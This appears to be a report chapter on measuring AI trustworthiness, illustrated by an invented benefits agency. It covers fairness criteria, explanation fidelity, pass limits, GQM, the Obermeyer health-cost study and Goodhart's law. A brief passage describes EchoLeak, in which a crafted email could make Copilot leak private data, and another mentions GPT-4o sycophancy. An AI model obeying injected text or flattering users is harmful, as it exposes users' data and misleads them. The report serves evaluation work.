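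What counts as safe depends on which dangers people have in mind. If the agency defined an unsafe answer as a violent or abusive one, it would probably find none in 2,000. A wrong refusal that leaves someone without rent money wouldn't count as unsafe, although it could endanger that person's health and property.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends metrics for an agent's process as well as its outcome. These include constraint violations and trace completeness, which is the share of the agent's activity that the logs record. An evaluator should read the two together. If the logs show no violations but cover only 70% of the agent's actions, the agent may still have violated constraints in the other 30%.

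Security is hard to measure because attackers adapt. Suppose testers try 200 known attacks on an AI assistant and 10 succeed. The developers block those 10, and the success rate falls from 5% to zero, but an attacker with a new idea may still get in. The rate also covers only the kinds of attack that testers try. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been fixed. An attacker could send a crafted email that might cause Copilot to expose private data without the user clicking on anything. A tester who only typed hostile messages into the chat window would not have found it. It helps to report how many hours a skilled tester needed to break the system, because a low success rate is weak evidence of security if testers spent little time trying.

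Resilience concerns what happens after something goes wrong. If the agency's database of benefit rules goes down, the assistant could refer people to the helpline or invent the missing rules. The agency can test this by switching the database off.

### Transparency and accountability

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, knowingly or not. This includes information about the training data, the model, and who decided to deploy the system and when. Accountability depends on transparency because people can't properly answer for a decision if they can't reconstruct how it was made.

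Much of what makes an AI system trustworthy lies outside the software. Suppose two agencies buy the same AI assistant. One has a named manager who corrects wrong advice within three days and compensates anyone who lost money. The other has a contact form, but nobody reads the messages. Every test of the assistant would give the same result for both agencies, even though only the first is accountable.

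An evaluator therefore has to test the organisation. The evaluator could pick 20 of the invented agency's past conversations at random and ask staff to find out which version of the assistant answered, which benefit rules it used and who approved that version. If staff succeed for 14 of them, the agency can trace 70% of the sample. The evaluator could also submit test complaints about wrong advice and record how many lead to a correction, and how quickly.

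Counting published documents is easier, but it can favour the wrong supplier. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that documents its system's limitations gives regulators, opponents in court and competitors a guide to its weaknesses, while a firm that discloses little avoids this risk. A buyer who counted known limitations would therefore prefer the firm that disclosed less, and counting pages instead would favour whichever firm wrote the most.

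Papakonstantinou and colleagues also note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. An organisation can become less accountable without changing its software, so the auditor should repeat these checks even if the agency hasn't changed the assistant.

### Explanations: fidelity and understanding

NIST uses transparency to mean knowing what happened in the system, explainability to mean knowing how the system reached its decision, and interpretability to mean knowing why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user.

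Suppose the invented agency also buys software that checks new claims for mistakes that could lead to an overpayment. When it flags a claim, the agency holds the payment for four weeks while a caseworker checks the claim. A dated log entry for the hold records what happened. A list of how much each part of the form added to the software's score shows how the software came to flag the claim. "We held your claim because the rent on your form is higher than the rent in your tenancy agreement" explains why the payment was held.

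A common technical metric is fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system does. One way to measure it is to turn the explanation into a simple rule and count how often the rule's decisions agree with the system's. If the rule "hold the claim when the two rents differ by more than £50" agrees with the system on 950 of 1,000 claims, its fidelity is 95%.

Mamun and colleagues also discuss validity and diversity as metrics. For explanations, these usually apply to counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different result, such as a different meal that would have prevented high blood sugar. A counterfactual is valid if the change would alter the system's output. A diverse set of counterfactuals gives the person several different options.

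An evaluator can calculate all three metrics without asking anyone to read an explanation. A printout of every calculation inside the software would have perfect fidelity, but no claimant could use it. Adel and colleagues note that an explanation for a clinician can include some statistics, while one for a patient must use ideas the public understands. The same text can therefore deserve a high score for one reader and a low score for another.

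The agency can test understanding by asking people to predict what the software will do. It shows a held claim to 400 volunteers, gives half of them the explanation, and asks them all whether the software would still hold the claim if the claimant corrected the rent. Suppose 124 of the 200 people with the explanation (62%) and 120 of the 200 without it (60%) answer correctly. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the agency has no good evidence that the explanation helps anyone, even though its fidelity is 95%.

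Asking people whether the explanation was clear can't replace this test, because people can feel they understand a false explanation. Qi and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage too much trust if they don't reflect what the system did. The agency needs the fidelity score to check that the explanation is true, and the prediction test to check that people can use it.

### Privacy

NIST describes privacy as covering freedom from intrusion, limits on observation and people's control over information about themselves. Testers can measure one part of this by planting invented personal records in the system's data and trying to extract them. If they recover none of 50, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 6%, using the rule of three for a 95% upper bound.

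Even a true rate of zero wouldn't have helped the claimant whose partner read her conversation on the family computer, because the assistant disclosed nothing to anyone but her. The rate also wouldn't cover inference, since a user who mentions a small village, an unusual job and a rare illness has probably revealed who they are without giving a name.

Measuring fairness can also conflict with protecting privacy. To check whether its software treats people with limited English fairly, the agency has to record which claimants have limited English, which means storing more personal data. NIST also notes that privacy-protecting techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness. The agency could limit the conflict by recording language only for a random sample of claimants who consent, although they may differ from those who refuse.

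### Three fairness criteria

Most statistical definitions of fairness compare groups. The invented agency's claim form is only in English, so people with limited English make more mistakes on it. After a year, the results of the claim-checking software look like this:

| | Limited English | Fluent English |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Claims with a mistake | 300 | 300 |
| Claims held | 400 | 400 |
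| Held, with a mistake | 240 | 240 |
| Held, without a mistake | 160 | 160 |

Three criteria give different verdicts on these results:

- **Demographic parity** requires the same share of each group to get the decision. The agency holds 40% of claims from people with limited English and 13.3% of the others, so the software fails.
- **Equal error rates** requires both the false-positive rate and the miss rate to be the same. The software misses 20% of mistakes in each group, but it holds 22.9% of correct claims from people with limited English (160 of 700) and 5.9% of correct claims from fluent speakers (160 of 2,700). It fails here too.
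- **Equal precision** requires flags to be right equally often. In each group, 60% of the held claims contain a mistake, so the software passes.

The supplier can truthfully advertise that a flag means the same thing whoever made the claim, and a claimants' group would still be right to reply that people with limited English who fill in the form correctly are almost four times as likely to have their payment held.

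In the United States, a similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal precision for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be right, and that no adjustment to the tool could have satisfied both criteria completely.

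### Why the criteria conflict

The proof uses only the definitions of the rates. In a group of N people, a share p, called the base rate, has the problem that the system is meant to detect. Let m be the miss rate and v the precision.

1. The group contains N × p true cases, and the system finds N × p × (1 − m) of them.
2. For every v correct flags there are 1 − v false ones, so the number of false flags is N × p × (1 − m) × (1 − v) / v.
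3. The false-positive rate is this number divided by the N × (1 − p) people who don't have the problem. N cancels out, which leaves

False-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

The agency's software has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, while the base rates are 30% and 10%:

- Limited English: 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.8 = 22.9%
- Fluent English: 0.1 / 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.8 = 5.9%

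In the table, each group has 160 false flags, but out of 700 correct claims in one group and 2,700 in the other. If base rates differ while precision and the miss rate are equal, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the system makes no false flags or finds no true cases.

The agency can still choose which of the three measures to leave unequal. If it required equal precision and a false-positive rate of 5.9% in both groups, the software would have to miss 79% of the mistakes in claims from people with limited English. If it required a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, precision would be 77% for people with limited English and 47% for fluent speakers.

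In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 COMPAS defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica found a ratio nearer to two, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Some critics attributed the imbalance to ProPublica's cut-off score of 4 and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at 7 too.

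### Choosing a criterion by the harm

Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and recommends looking at what happens to people when a fairness criterion is not met. Those effects depend on what the organisation does when the system flags a case.

| Use of the flag | Harm to compare between groups | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty or delay | People suffer it without cause | Equal false-positive rates |
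| An offer of help | People who need help don't get it | Equal miss rates |
| Evidence for a member of staff | Staff trust flags that are often wrong for one group | Equal precision |
| A school place or a job | One group gets a smaller share of the places | Demographic parity |

Chouldechova measures the harm from penalties by the gap between groups in the average penalty given to people who did nothing wrong. This equals the penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. A hold lasts 28 days, so among people who made no mistake, those with limited English wait on average 28 × (0.229 − 0.059), or almost 5 days, longer than fluent speakers. That seems a good reason for the agency to prioritise equal false-positive rates.

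The same score can need a different criterion when it is used for a different purpose. US federal courts use a tool called PCRA to decide which offenders need more support, so a high score can benefit the offender. Similarly, if the agency used its flags to offer people help with the form, a false flag would do the claimant little harm, and the miss rate would matter more.

Demographic parity suits decisions such as school admissions, where a law may require equal proportions. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. It would also be hard to justify for the agency's holds, because the agency could satisfy it by holding more correct claims from fluent speakers, which would help nobody.

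### Compromises between the criteria

The formula rules out exact equality on every criterion, but an organisation might accept small gaps on several. In the following options, the miss rate stays at 20% in both groups:

| | False-positive rate (limited / fluent) | Precision (limited / fluent) | Correct claims held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 22.9% / 5.9% | 60% / 60% | 320 |
| Compromise | 15% / 8% | 70% / 53% | 321 |
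| Equal error rates | 10% / 10% | 77% / 47% | 340 |

The compromise cuts the gap in false-positive rates from 17 percentage points to 7 but results in a 17-point gap in precision. All three options are mathematically possible, but the software may not be able to achieve them. Setting a separate cut-off for each group would also change the miss rates, and some laws may treat it as discrimination. Even with the compromise, someone still has to compare the harms and decide how large a gap in precision to accept for a smaller gap in false-positive rates.

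If more accurate software raised precision to 90% in both groups, the false-positive rates would fall to 3.8% and 1.0%. The gap would shrink from 17 points to less than 3, but the ratio would still be almost four to one. An organisation that sets a limit on unfairness therefore needs to say whether the limit applies to the difference or the ratio.

The agency may do better to lower the base rate. If a translated form halved the share of claims from people with limited English that contain mistakes, from 30% to 15%, their false-positive rate would fall from 22.9% to 9.4% with no change in precision or the miss rate.

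All these figures are reliable only if the agency knows which claims contain mistakes. If caseworkers check claims from people with limited English more thoroughly, they will find more mistakes there, and part of the gap in base rates will come from the extra checking. To avoid this, the agency could have staff check a random sample of claims from both groups equally thoroughly, without telling them which claims the software flagged.

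Error rates are also hard to measure for small groups. If only 30 correct claims came from screen reader users, a measured false-positive rate of 23% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 38%. Developers still need to compare groups even if they delete the sensitive information. Adel and colleagues note that models can often infer race from details such as a person's address.

A system can pass all of these tests and still be unfair. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are balanced across groups but which people with disabilities can't use. The agency's figures leave out anyone who gave up on the form, because they cover only people who submitted a claim.

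### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Organisations often measure trustworthiness by asking people whether they trust the system. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, the qualities that would justify trust, from its perceived trustworthiness, a person's assessment of those qualities. They reviewed 43 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at two leading AI ethics conferences and found that researchers often confuse measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness. There is little theory about how questionnaire results, which show what users believe, relate to error rates, which show what the system does.

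Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit method of verifying or validating the measures in 34 of the 43 papers, and 5 of the other 9 used surveys. The papers also concentrated on some qualities far more than others, with transparency coming up in 21 and safety in only 3.

A common alternative to questionnaires is to measure reliance, or how often people follow the system's advice. This can mislead just as badly. Suppose the invented assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and the agency tries two designs for the page:

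| | Plain page | Page with a link to the official rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 855 | 810 |
| Wrong answers followed | 95 | 30 |
| Total reliance | 95% | 84% |

The plain page scores better on reliance, but its users act on three times as many wrong answers as users of the page with the link. The link prevents 65 of those mistakes but leads people to ignore 45 more right answers. The page with the link is therefore the better design unless ignoring a right answer is more than about 1.4 times as bad as following a wrong one. The agency can judge this only if it reports results for right and wrong answers separately.

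Trust ratings can fall when a system improves. If an assistant began warning people when it was unsure, some would probably rate it as less trustworthy, even though they would have better information. Sellers have little reason to add such a warning. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that companies will design products to tell users the product deserves only moderate trust, since that could reduce sales.

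Perceived trust is still worth measuring, because people who distrust a sound assistant may never claim their benefits. But the agency should compare it with the assistant's error rate. If users trust the assistant equally on benefits where it is right 99% of the time and on those where it is right only 80%, they can't tell good advice from bad.

### The dispute over composite scores

A buyer comparing ten products on seven characteristics has 70 results to read, and may well want one number for each product. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make an economic case for simpler comparisons, arguing that if buyers can't tell trustworthy systems from imitations, they discount every seller's claims, and firms get no return on the money they spend on safety. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely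 to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The paper, which the Digital Trust Council published to promote certification, calls for independent certificates based on real-world outcomes, so that buyers can compare systems.

The main obstacle to a single score, as Mehrotra and colleagues describe it, is that there is no correct way to convert different characteristics to a common scale, because no fact determines how much trustworthiness a given explainability score is worth. NIST says that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting and that few settings involve all of them. It also says that analysis can reveal a trade-off but can't settle it, because how to resolve it depends on the values at stake.

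Suppose a certifier scores two assistants out of 10 on each of three qualities, including accuracy and privacy. An agency gives accuracy 60% of the weight and the other two qualities 20% each. A refuge for people leaving violent partners gives privacy 60% and the other two 20% each.

| | Accuracy | Privacy | Explanations | Agency's composite | Refuge's composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
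| Assistant Y | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The agency is right to buy X, and the refuge is right to buy Y. A certifier who published only the agency's ranking would steer the refuge towards X, which is worse for its needs.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a vendor that offers border authorities two face-recognition systems for airports. Both have passed the same tests and are equally accurate, but one is faster. The vendor charges far more for the faster one and justifies the price by pointing to its higher score on an index of "system operational adequacy". The authorities object that speed makes no practical difference when passengers are queuing anyway. If they had only the index, they couldn't see that they were paying extra just for speed.

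Developers can respond to such objections by declaring the weights. Mehrotra and colleagues want developers to explain why they chose each characteristic and metric, and how they combined them. In the example with X and Y, a buyer who keeps the weight for explanations at 20% can then work out that X scores higher overall only if accuracy gets more than about 53% of the total weight.

Another reply is to publish a profile that lists the result for each characteristic without combining them into a total. Ferrario recommends standardised trustworthiness reports that auditors can check, so that people can compare systems across uses and over time. A fair objection to profiles is that busy buyers will weight the results anyway, perhaps by looking only at the familiar characteristics. A certifier can address this by publishing the profile with a few composite scores, each for a named kind of user.

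Ferrario's framework includes a "trustworthiness level", which combines a system's requirements into one signal for monitoring. This is easier to defend than a general ranking, because the system's purpose and requirements stay the same from one month to the next. But better accuracy could still hide worse fairness, so whoever monitors the system should keep a separate alarm for each requirement.

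A certifier could require a minimum result on every characteristic instead of using a composite, which fits NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Nobody would then have to decide how much accuracy makes up for a loss of privacy. But the certificate would have to name the use it covers, because a privacy minimum that is adequate for general questions about benefits could be dangerously low for the refuge.

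A profile also lets the invented agency leave entries blank. A composite score would need a number for how well people understand the explanations, but in a profile the agency can state that its test with 400 volunteers found no clear benefit and that it doesn't yet know whether a better explanation would help.

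## Tying metrics and pass limits to organisational goals

Whether the invented agency should launch its assistant depends on what it wants the assistant to achieve and how much harm it will accept, so it can't decide from a profile of results alone. Software engineers have a method for deriving metrics from goals, which predates most of the AI systems people now test with it.

### The Goal-Question-Metric method

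The Goal-Question-Metric method (GQM) grew out of work in the late 1970s, when Victor Basili and David Weiss were studying changes and defects in flight dynamics software at a NASA research centre. They could have counted almost anything, so they first wrote down what they wanted to know. In GQM, an organisation states a goal, breaks it into questions that would show whether it has reached the goal, and then chooses metrics that answer the questions. Once it has collected the data, it uses them to answer the questions and uses the answers to assess the goal.

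Van Solingen and Berghout's (1999) book on the method draws on their work with a Schlumberger division that made equipment for petrol stations. The division had first chosen its software metrics from general quality standards. It found that it was collecting some data that nobody used and lacked other data that people needed.

GQM has a template for writing the goal, with five parts: the object to study, the purpose, the focus, the viewpoint and the context. For the invented assistant, the agency might write:

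- Object: the benefits assistant
- Purpose: to decide whether to launch it
- Focus: whether its advice on eligibility is correct and clear
- Viewpoint: people who qualify for a benefit
- Context: a public website that people use without logging in

The questions depend heavily on whose viewpoint the agency chooses. If it replaced "people who qualify" with "the finance director", the questions would be about overpayments and staff costs, and might not cover wrong refusals at all.

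Van Solingen and Berghout recommend getting the questions from interviews with people who know the work, here caseworkers and claimants. The agency ends up with five questions.

| Question | Metric | Data |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the assistant tell eligible people they don't qualify? | Share of wrong refusals | 400 test enquiries from eligible people |
| How often do eligible people get a correct and definite answer? | Share of such answers | The same 400 enquiries |
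| Do people understand a correct answer? | Share who say they would give up after reading it | 200 volunteers |
| Do people with limited English get worse answers? | Difference in error rates | 200 paired enquiries |
| Do eligible people go on to claim? | None before launch | None |

Staff can use one set of enquiries to answer two questions, so they don't have to write another 400. The question in the last row has no metric, and the agency now has to find one or record the gap.

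The agency then checks the table against the figures it already collects. Its weekly report includes the number of people who use the assistant each day, which does not help answer any of the five questions. Before deciding whether to drop this figure, the staff ask who wanted it. The head of communications did, because the minister has promised shorter queues on the helpline. That is a second goal, which nobody had written down. The number of users is a poor measure of it, since people may use the assistant and then ring anyway. The weekly number of calls about eligibility would be a better one.

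Keeping the question separate from the metric also makes a poor metric easier to replace. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer judge whether the metric is appropriate.

Software can now do some of this questioning. *Litmus* (2026) describes a system that reads an AI product's source code, asks its developers what they want to evaluate, and proposes metrics. The system then challenges each proposal, for instance on whether a higher value is really better. Its designers judge the whole set of metrics by coverage and redundancy. Source code is a good guide to what a system can do, but it won't contain commitments such as a minister's promise.

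### Goals above the test

Testers can answer all of a test's questions even when the test is irrelevant to the organisation. *GQM+Strategies* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007) extends the Goal Question Metric (GQM) method to address this problem. The organisation chooses a strategy for each goal, derives lower-level goals from that strategy, and sets metrics at every level. It also records the assumptions that connect the levels.

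Suppose the agency's main goal is to increase the number of eligible households receiving housing benefit by 5% within two years. Its strategy is to tell people what they qualify for, partly through the assistant. The agency assumes that people don't claim because they don't know they can. If most of them know but give up halfway through a long form, the assistant could pass every test without bringing in many new claims.

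Metrics at both levels could let the agency find this out. If the assistant's advice is accurate and widely used but the number of claims doesn't rise, the assumption is probably wrong, and the agency should work on the form. If claims rise while the advice is poor, something else is probably responsible. Basili and colleagues also ask organisations to record which goals compete. Here, the goals of shorter queues and more claims could conflict, because unsure people often need to talk to someone before they apply.

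Their paper illustrates the method with a single example company, so it explains how to use the method but doesn't show that it leads to better decisions. The method also takes a lot of work. In a foreword to van Solingen and Berghout's book, Basili admits that tailoring goals and measures to each organisation is harder than handing out a standard set.

### TEVV-Athlon and the UK framework

Two recent government frameworks apply similar ideas to AI but have opposite starting points. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) starts from the organisation's objectives. According to NIST, test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) should provide evidence that a system meets individual or organisational goals while keeping negative impacts low. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, from "Events" and "Tools" that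 produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

The framework has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists. The invented agency might follow them like this:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The agency writes down the decision it faces and what it needs to know, much as it did with the GQM template.
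2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure and designs the test enquiries, the sessions with claimants and the scoring rules.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs them.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the launch, including what they leave uncertain.

Marks, a risk consultant, thinks the last stage may matter most, and before relying on any result would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions affected them, and what it didn't test. These are good questions to ask a supplier, whose tests may have had little to do with the buyer's use. But the framework has no standard list of tests, so two suppliers could follow it and produce results that a buyer can't compare.

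The UK's cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, does come with a list. It has 21 quality attributes, from fairness to portability, and shows where each belongs in seven phases of a system's life and nine testing modules. Departments can adapt all of it, and the amount of testing should match the possible impact. The evaluator's job changes along the way:

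- In planning, the team writes down target values for its main metrics, such as the highest acceptable error rate.
- While preparing data and training the model, it checks the quality of the data and looks for early signs of bias.
- In validation, it compares the results with the targets, attribute by attribute, and recommends whether to go ahead.
- Before and during deployment, it confirms that staff can override the system and shut it down, and senior managers record their approval.
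- In live use, it watches for changes and repeats the tests.

A team could fill in all 21 rows of such a list without asking what the service is for, which is the weakness GQM was designed to avoid. The list is better for finding omissions. For example, it includes the time needed to shut the system down completely, a metric that none of the agency's five questions would have produced. With 10,000 enquiries a month, an assistant that starts giving bad advice on a Friday evening could answer more than 800 people before anyone switches it off on Monday morning. The agency can write its own questions first and then check the list for anything it missed.

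### From risk appetite to a pass limit

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) describes a metric as tracking progress towards a set target. Neither GQM nor TEVV-Athlon supplies a number for that target, so somebody has to set it.

The usual starting point is risk appetite, the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its goals. Organisations tend to express it in words. The invented agency's board might say that it has "very low appetite for errors that cost people money", which no tester can use. To turn this into a pass limit, the agency has to go through several steps:

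1. The board says how much harm it would tolerate. After some argument, it settles on 10 people a month losing a payment because of the assistant.
2. The staff estimate how many severe errors would cause that much harm. They don't yet know how many people would act on a severe error, so they assume that everyone would. That allows 10 severe errors a month.
3. They divide by the expected use. With 10,000 enquiries a month, the limit is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%.
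4. They decide what counts as meeting it. The board wants the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be no higher than 0.1%, so that a lucky result isn't enough.

The calculation also shows that the agency's earlier limit was too loose. It allowed the system to wrongly refuse 2% of the 2,000 eligible people who ask each month, which is 40 people. Even if only half of them gave up, 20 would lose a payment. Nobody had noticed because nobody had converted the percentage into a number of people. The agency has to repeat the conversion if use grows, because at 20,000 enquiries a month an error rate of 0.1% would mean 20 severe errors.

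The board should also ask how well people are served now. If helpline staff make severe errors in 0.3% of calls, an assistant with a rate of 0.2% would fail the test, and people would keep getting worse advice than it would have given them. That is a reason to consider a looser limit, but not a decisive one, because an assistant may give the same wrong answer to everyone in the same situation, whereas staff make different mistakes.

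Whoever sets the limit should be answerable for the harm. In the UK framework, senior owners and governance boards decide whether to launch, and testers supply the evidence and a recommendation. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide, similarly wants senior leaders to oversee technology risk as part of the organisation's wider objectives. Developers and suppliers shouldn't set the limit, since they gain from a pass. Testers shouldn't either, but they need to tell the board what a limit would cost to check. This arrangement leaves out the claimants. A company can choose how much of its own money to risk, but the agency's board is deciding how many other people may lose theirs, so it should at least hear from a claimants' group before it chooses between limits of 10 and 2.

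The board has to do all this before it sees any results, just as it does when choosing its rule for conflicting evidence. Once a version has scored 0.15%, everyone knows that a limit of 0.1% means months of delay and a limit of 0.2% means a launch, so it is easy to find reasons for 0.2%. The EU AI Act requires thresholds for high-risk systems to be defined in advance. If there is a good reason to change a limit later, such as a new law that lets people backdate their claims, the agency should record the reason and apply the new limit to a fresh test.

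### A weighted sum or a limit

In the agency's 2,000 test enquiries, version A gave a complete and correct answer to 1,560 and version B to 1,400. Most of the others ended with a referral to staff. Including the severe errors, the results per 1,000 enquiries are

- Version A: 780 resolved, 1 severe error
- Version B: 700 resolved, none observed

One way to choose is a weighted sum, which subtracts w points for each severe error. A scores 780 − w and B scores 700, so A wins unless a severe error outweighs 80 resolved enquiries. (The earlier comparison between the two versions broke even at 20 because it weighed severe errors against wrong forms and gave no credit for resolved enquiries.)

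The sum lets good results offset bad ones without limit. With a weight of 50, a version that resolved 900 enquiries and made 4 severe errors would score 900 − 200 = 700, the same as B. At 10,000 enquiries a month, it would make 40 severe errors, four times what the board said it would tolerate.

A limit prevents this by ruling out any version that testing hasn't shown to have a severe-error rate of 0.1% or less, however many enquiries it resolves. Neither version has met the limit yet. B made no severe errors in 2,000 answers, but by the rule of three this shows only that its rate is probably below 0.15%. A made two severe errors in 2,000, so it would have passed if the board had applied its limit to the measured rate of 0.1%, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

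The agency could run a new test of version B with 3,000 fresh enquiries and launch it only if it makes no severe errors. If B's true rate of severe errors is one in 10,000, it has a 74% chance of passing. Meanwhile, the agency could launch a narrower service in which a caseworker checks every refusal and deadline before the user sees it.

Limits also have two problems. A useless assistant can meet a limit, like the version that can never tell. A limit also treats 0.09% and 0.001% as equally good, but 0.09% and 0.11% as completely different. The agency can deal with the first problem by excluding versions that fail the limit, then choosing the remaining version that resolves the most enquiries. The second is harder to avoid, and a board arguing over a hundredth of a percentage point should probably look at the individual errors instead.

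### Guardrail metrics in online experiments

Companies that run A/B tests on websites often combine the two approaches. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), a standard textbook, describes an "overall evaluation criterion", which may be a weighted sum of several goals, and separate guardrail metrics. A guardrail metric here measures something the team isn't trying to improve but doesn't want to make worse, such as page load time or the number of crashes. (In NIST's ARIA pilot, a guardrail meant a rule about what an application may share.) A new version that raises sales may still be held back if it makes the site much slower. When OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on users, it had no guardrail metric for sycophancy.

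Teams can apply a guardrail leniently or strictly. The lenient rule blocks a version only if the test shows a statistically significant deterioration. Suppose 500 people use the old assistant and 500 use a new one, with no severe errors in the first group and two in the second. Two errors could easily be due to chance, so the new version passes. Smaller tests are easier to pass under this rule. The strict rule, called a non-inferiority test, requires evidence that any deterioration is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the new version fails because 500 people are far too few to show that. The strict rule makes more sense for severe harm because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch.

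Guardrails usually compare a new version with the current one, so they can't replace a fixed limit. If the agency let each release raise the severe-error rate by up to 0.02 percentage points, ten releases could all pass and together add 0.2 points, twice the board's limit.

### A health programme that predicted cost

Even when all of this goes well, a system can harm people if its metric serves the organisation's goal and not theirs. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so many organisations use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates in 2019, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

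Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital. It gave each patient a risk score by predicting, from insurance records but not race, how much their care would cost in the following year. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration by the programme, and the others above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor for a decision. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could check how ill patients with the same score were.

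At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

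The software predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, so it would have passed a test of calibration by race. But Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because poverty and distrust kept some of them from getting care, and perhaps because doctors treated them differently. Because the software used cost as a measure of need, it underestimated the needs of Black patients.

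To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Model trained to predict | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
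| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Total cost was a poor proxy for both the hospital's goal and patients' needs. A manager who judged the models by total cost would reject the one that predicts illness, because the patients it selects account for 12.1% of spending, compared with 16.5% for the other model. But a care programme saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the two models perform almost equally on avoidable costs. Using the illness model would therefore have nearly doubled the share of Black patients with little loss to the hospital's own goal.

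The study covered one hospital and counted chronic conditions from medical records, which miss undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap was larger than the counts showed. Blood pressure and diabetes tests showed a gap in the same direction.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients did. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a combination of cost and health, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. The paper didn't name the company, but journalists identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum replied that the model predicted cost well, as intended, and was only one of several things doctors should consider. In October 2019, New York's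 insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

A pass limit on the software's error in predicting costs would not have helped, because the software would have met any reasonable limit. Filling in the viewpoint in the GQM template might have helped, because an insurer would ask which patients will cost the most, while a patient would ask who most needs a nurse.

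The invented agency could make the same mistake with the word "resolved". In testing, staff read each answer and judge whether it is complete and correct. That would take too long after launch, so someone may suggest counting an enquiry as resolved if the log shows no referral and the helpline gets no further contact about it. That measure fits the minister's promise of shorter queues well, but it would also count as a success every eligible person who believed a wrong refusal and gave up.

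## When a chosen metric stops being informative

Counting an enquiry as resolved when nobody rings the helpline might work in the first months after launch, when most of the invented agency's users who don't ring may well have got a good answer. But once managers judge the developers by this count, the easiest way to raise it is to move the helpline number to the bottom of the page, which doesn't improve the advice.

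Goodhart's law describes this kind of failure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version doesn't explain why the measure fails, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

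### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

The regressional mechanism needs no bad behaviour from anyone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

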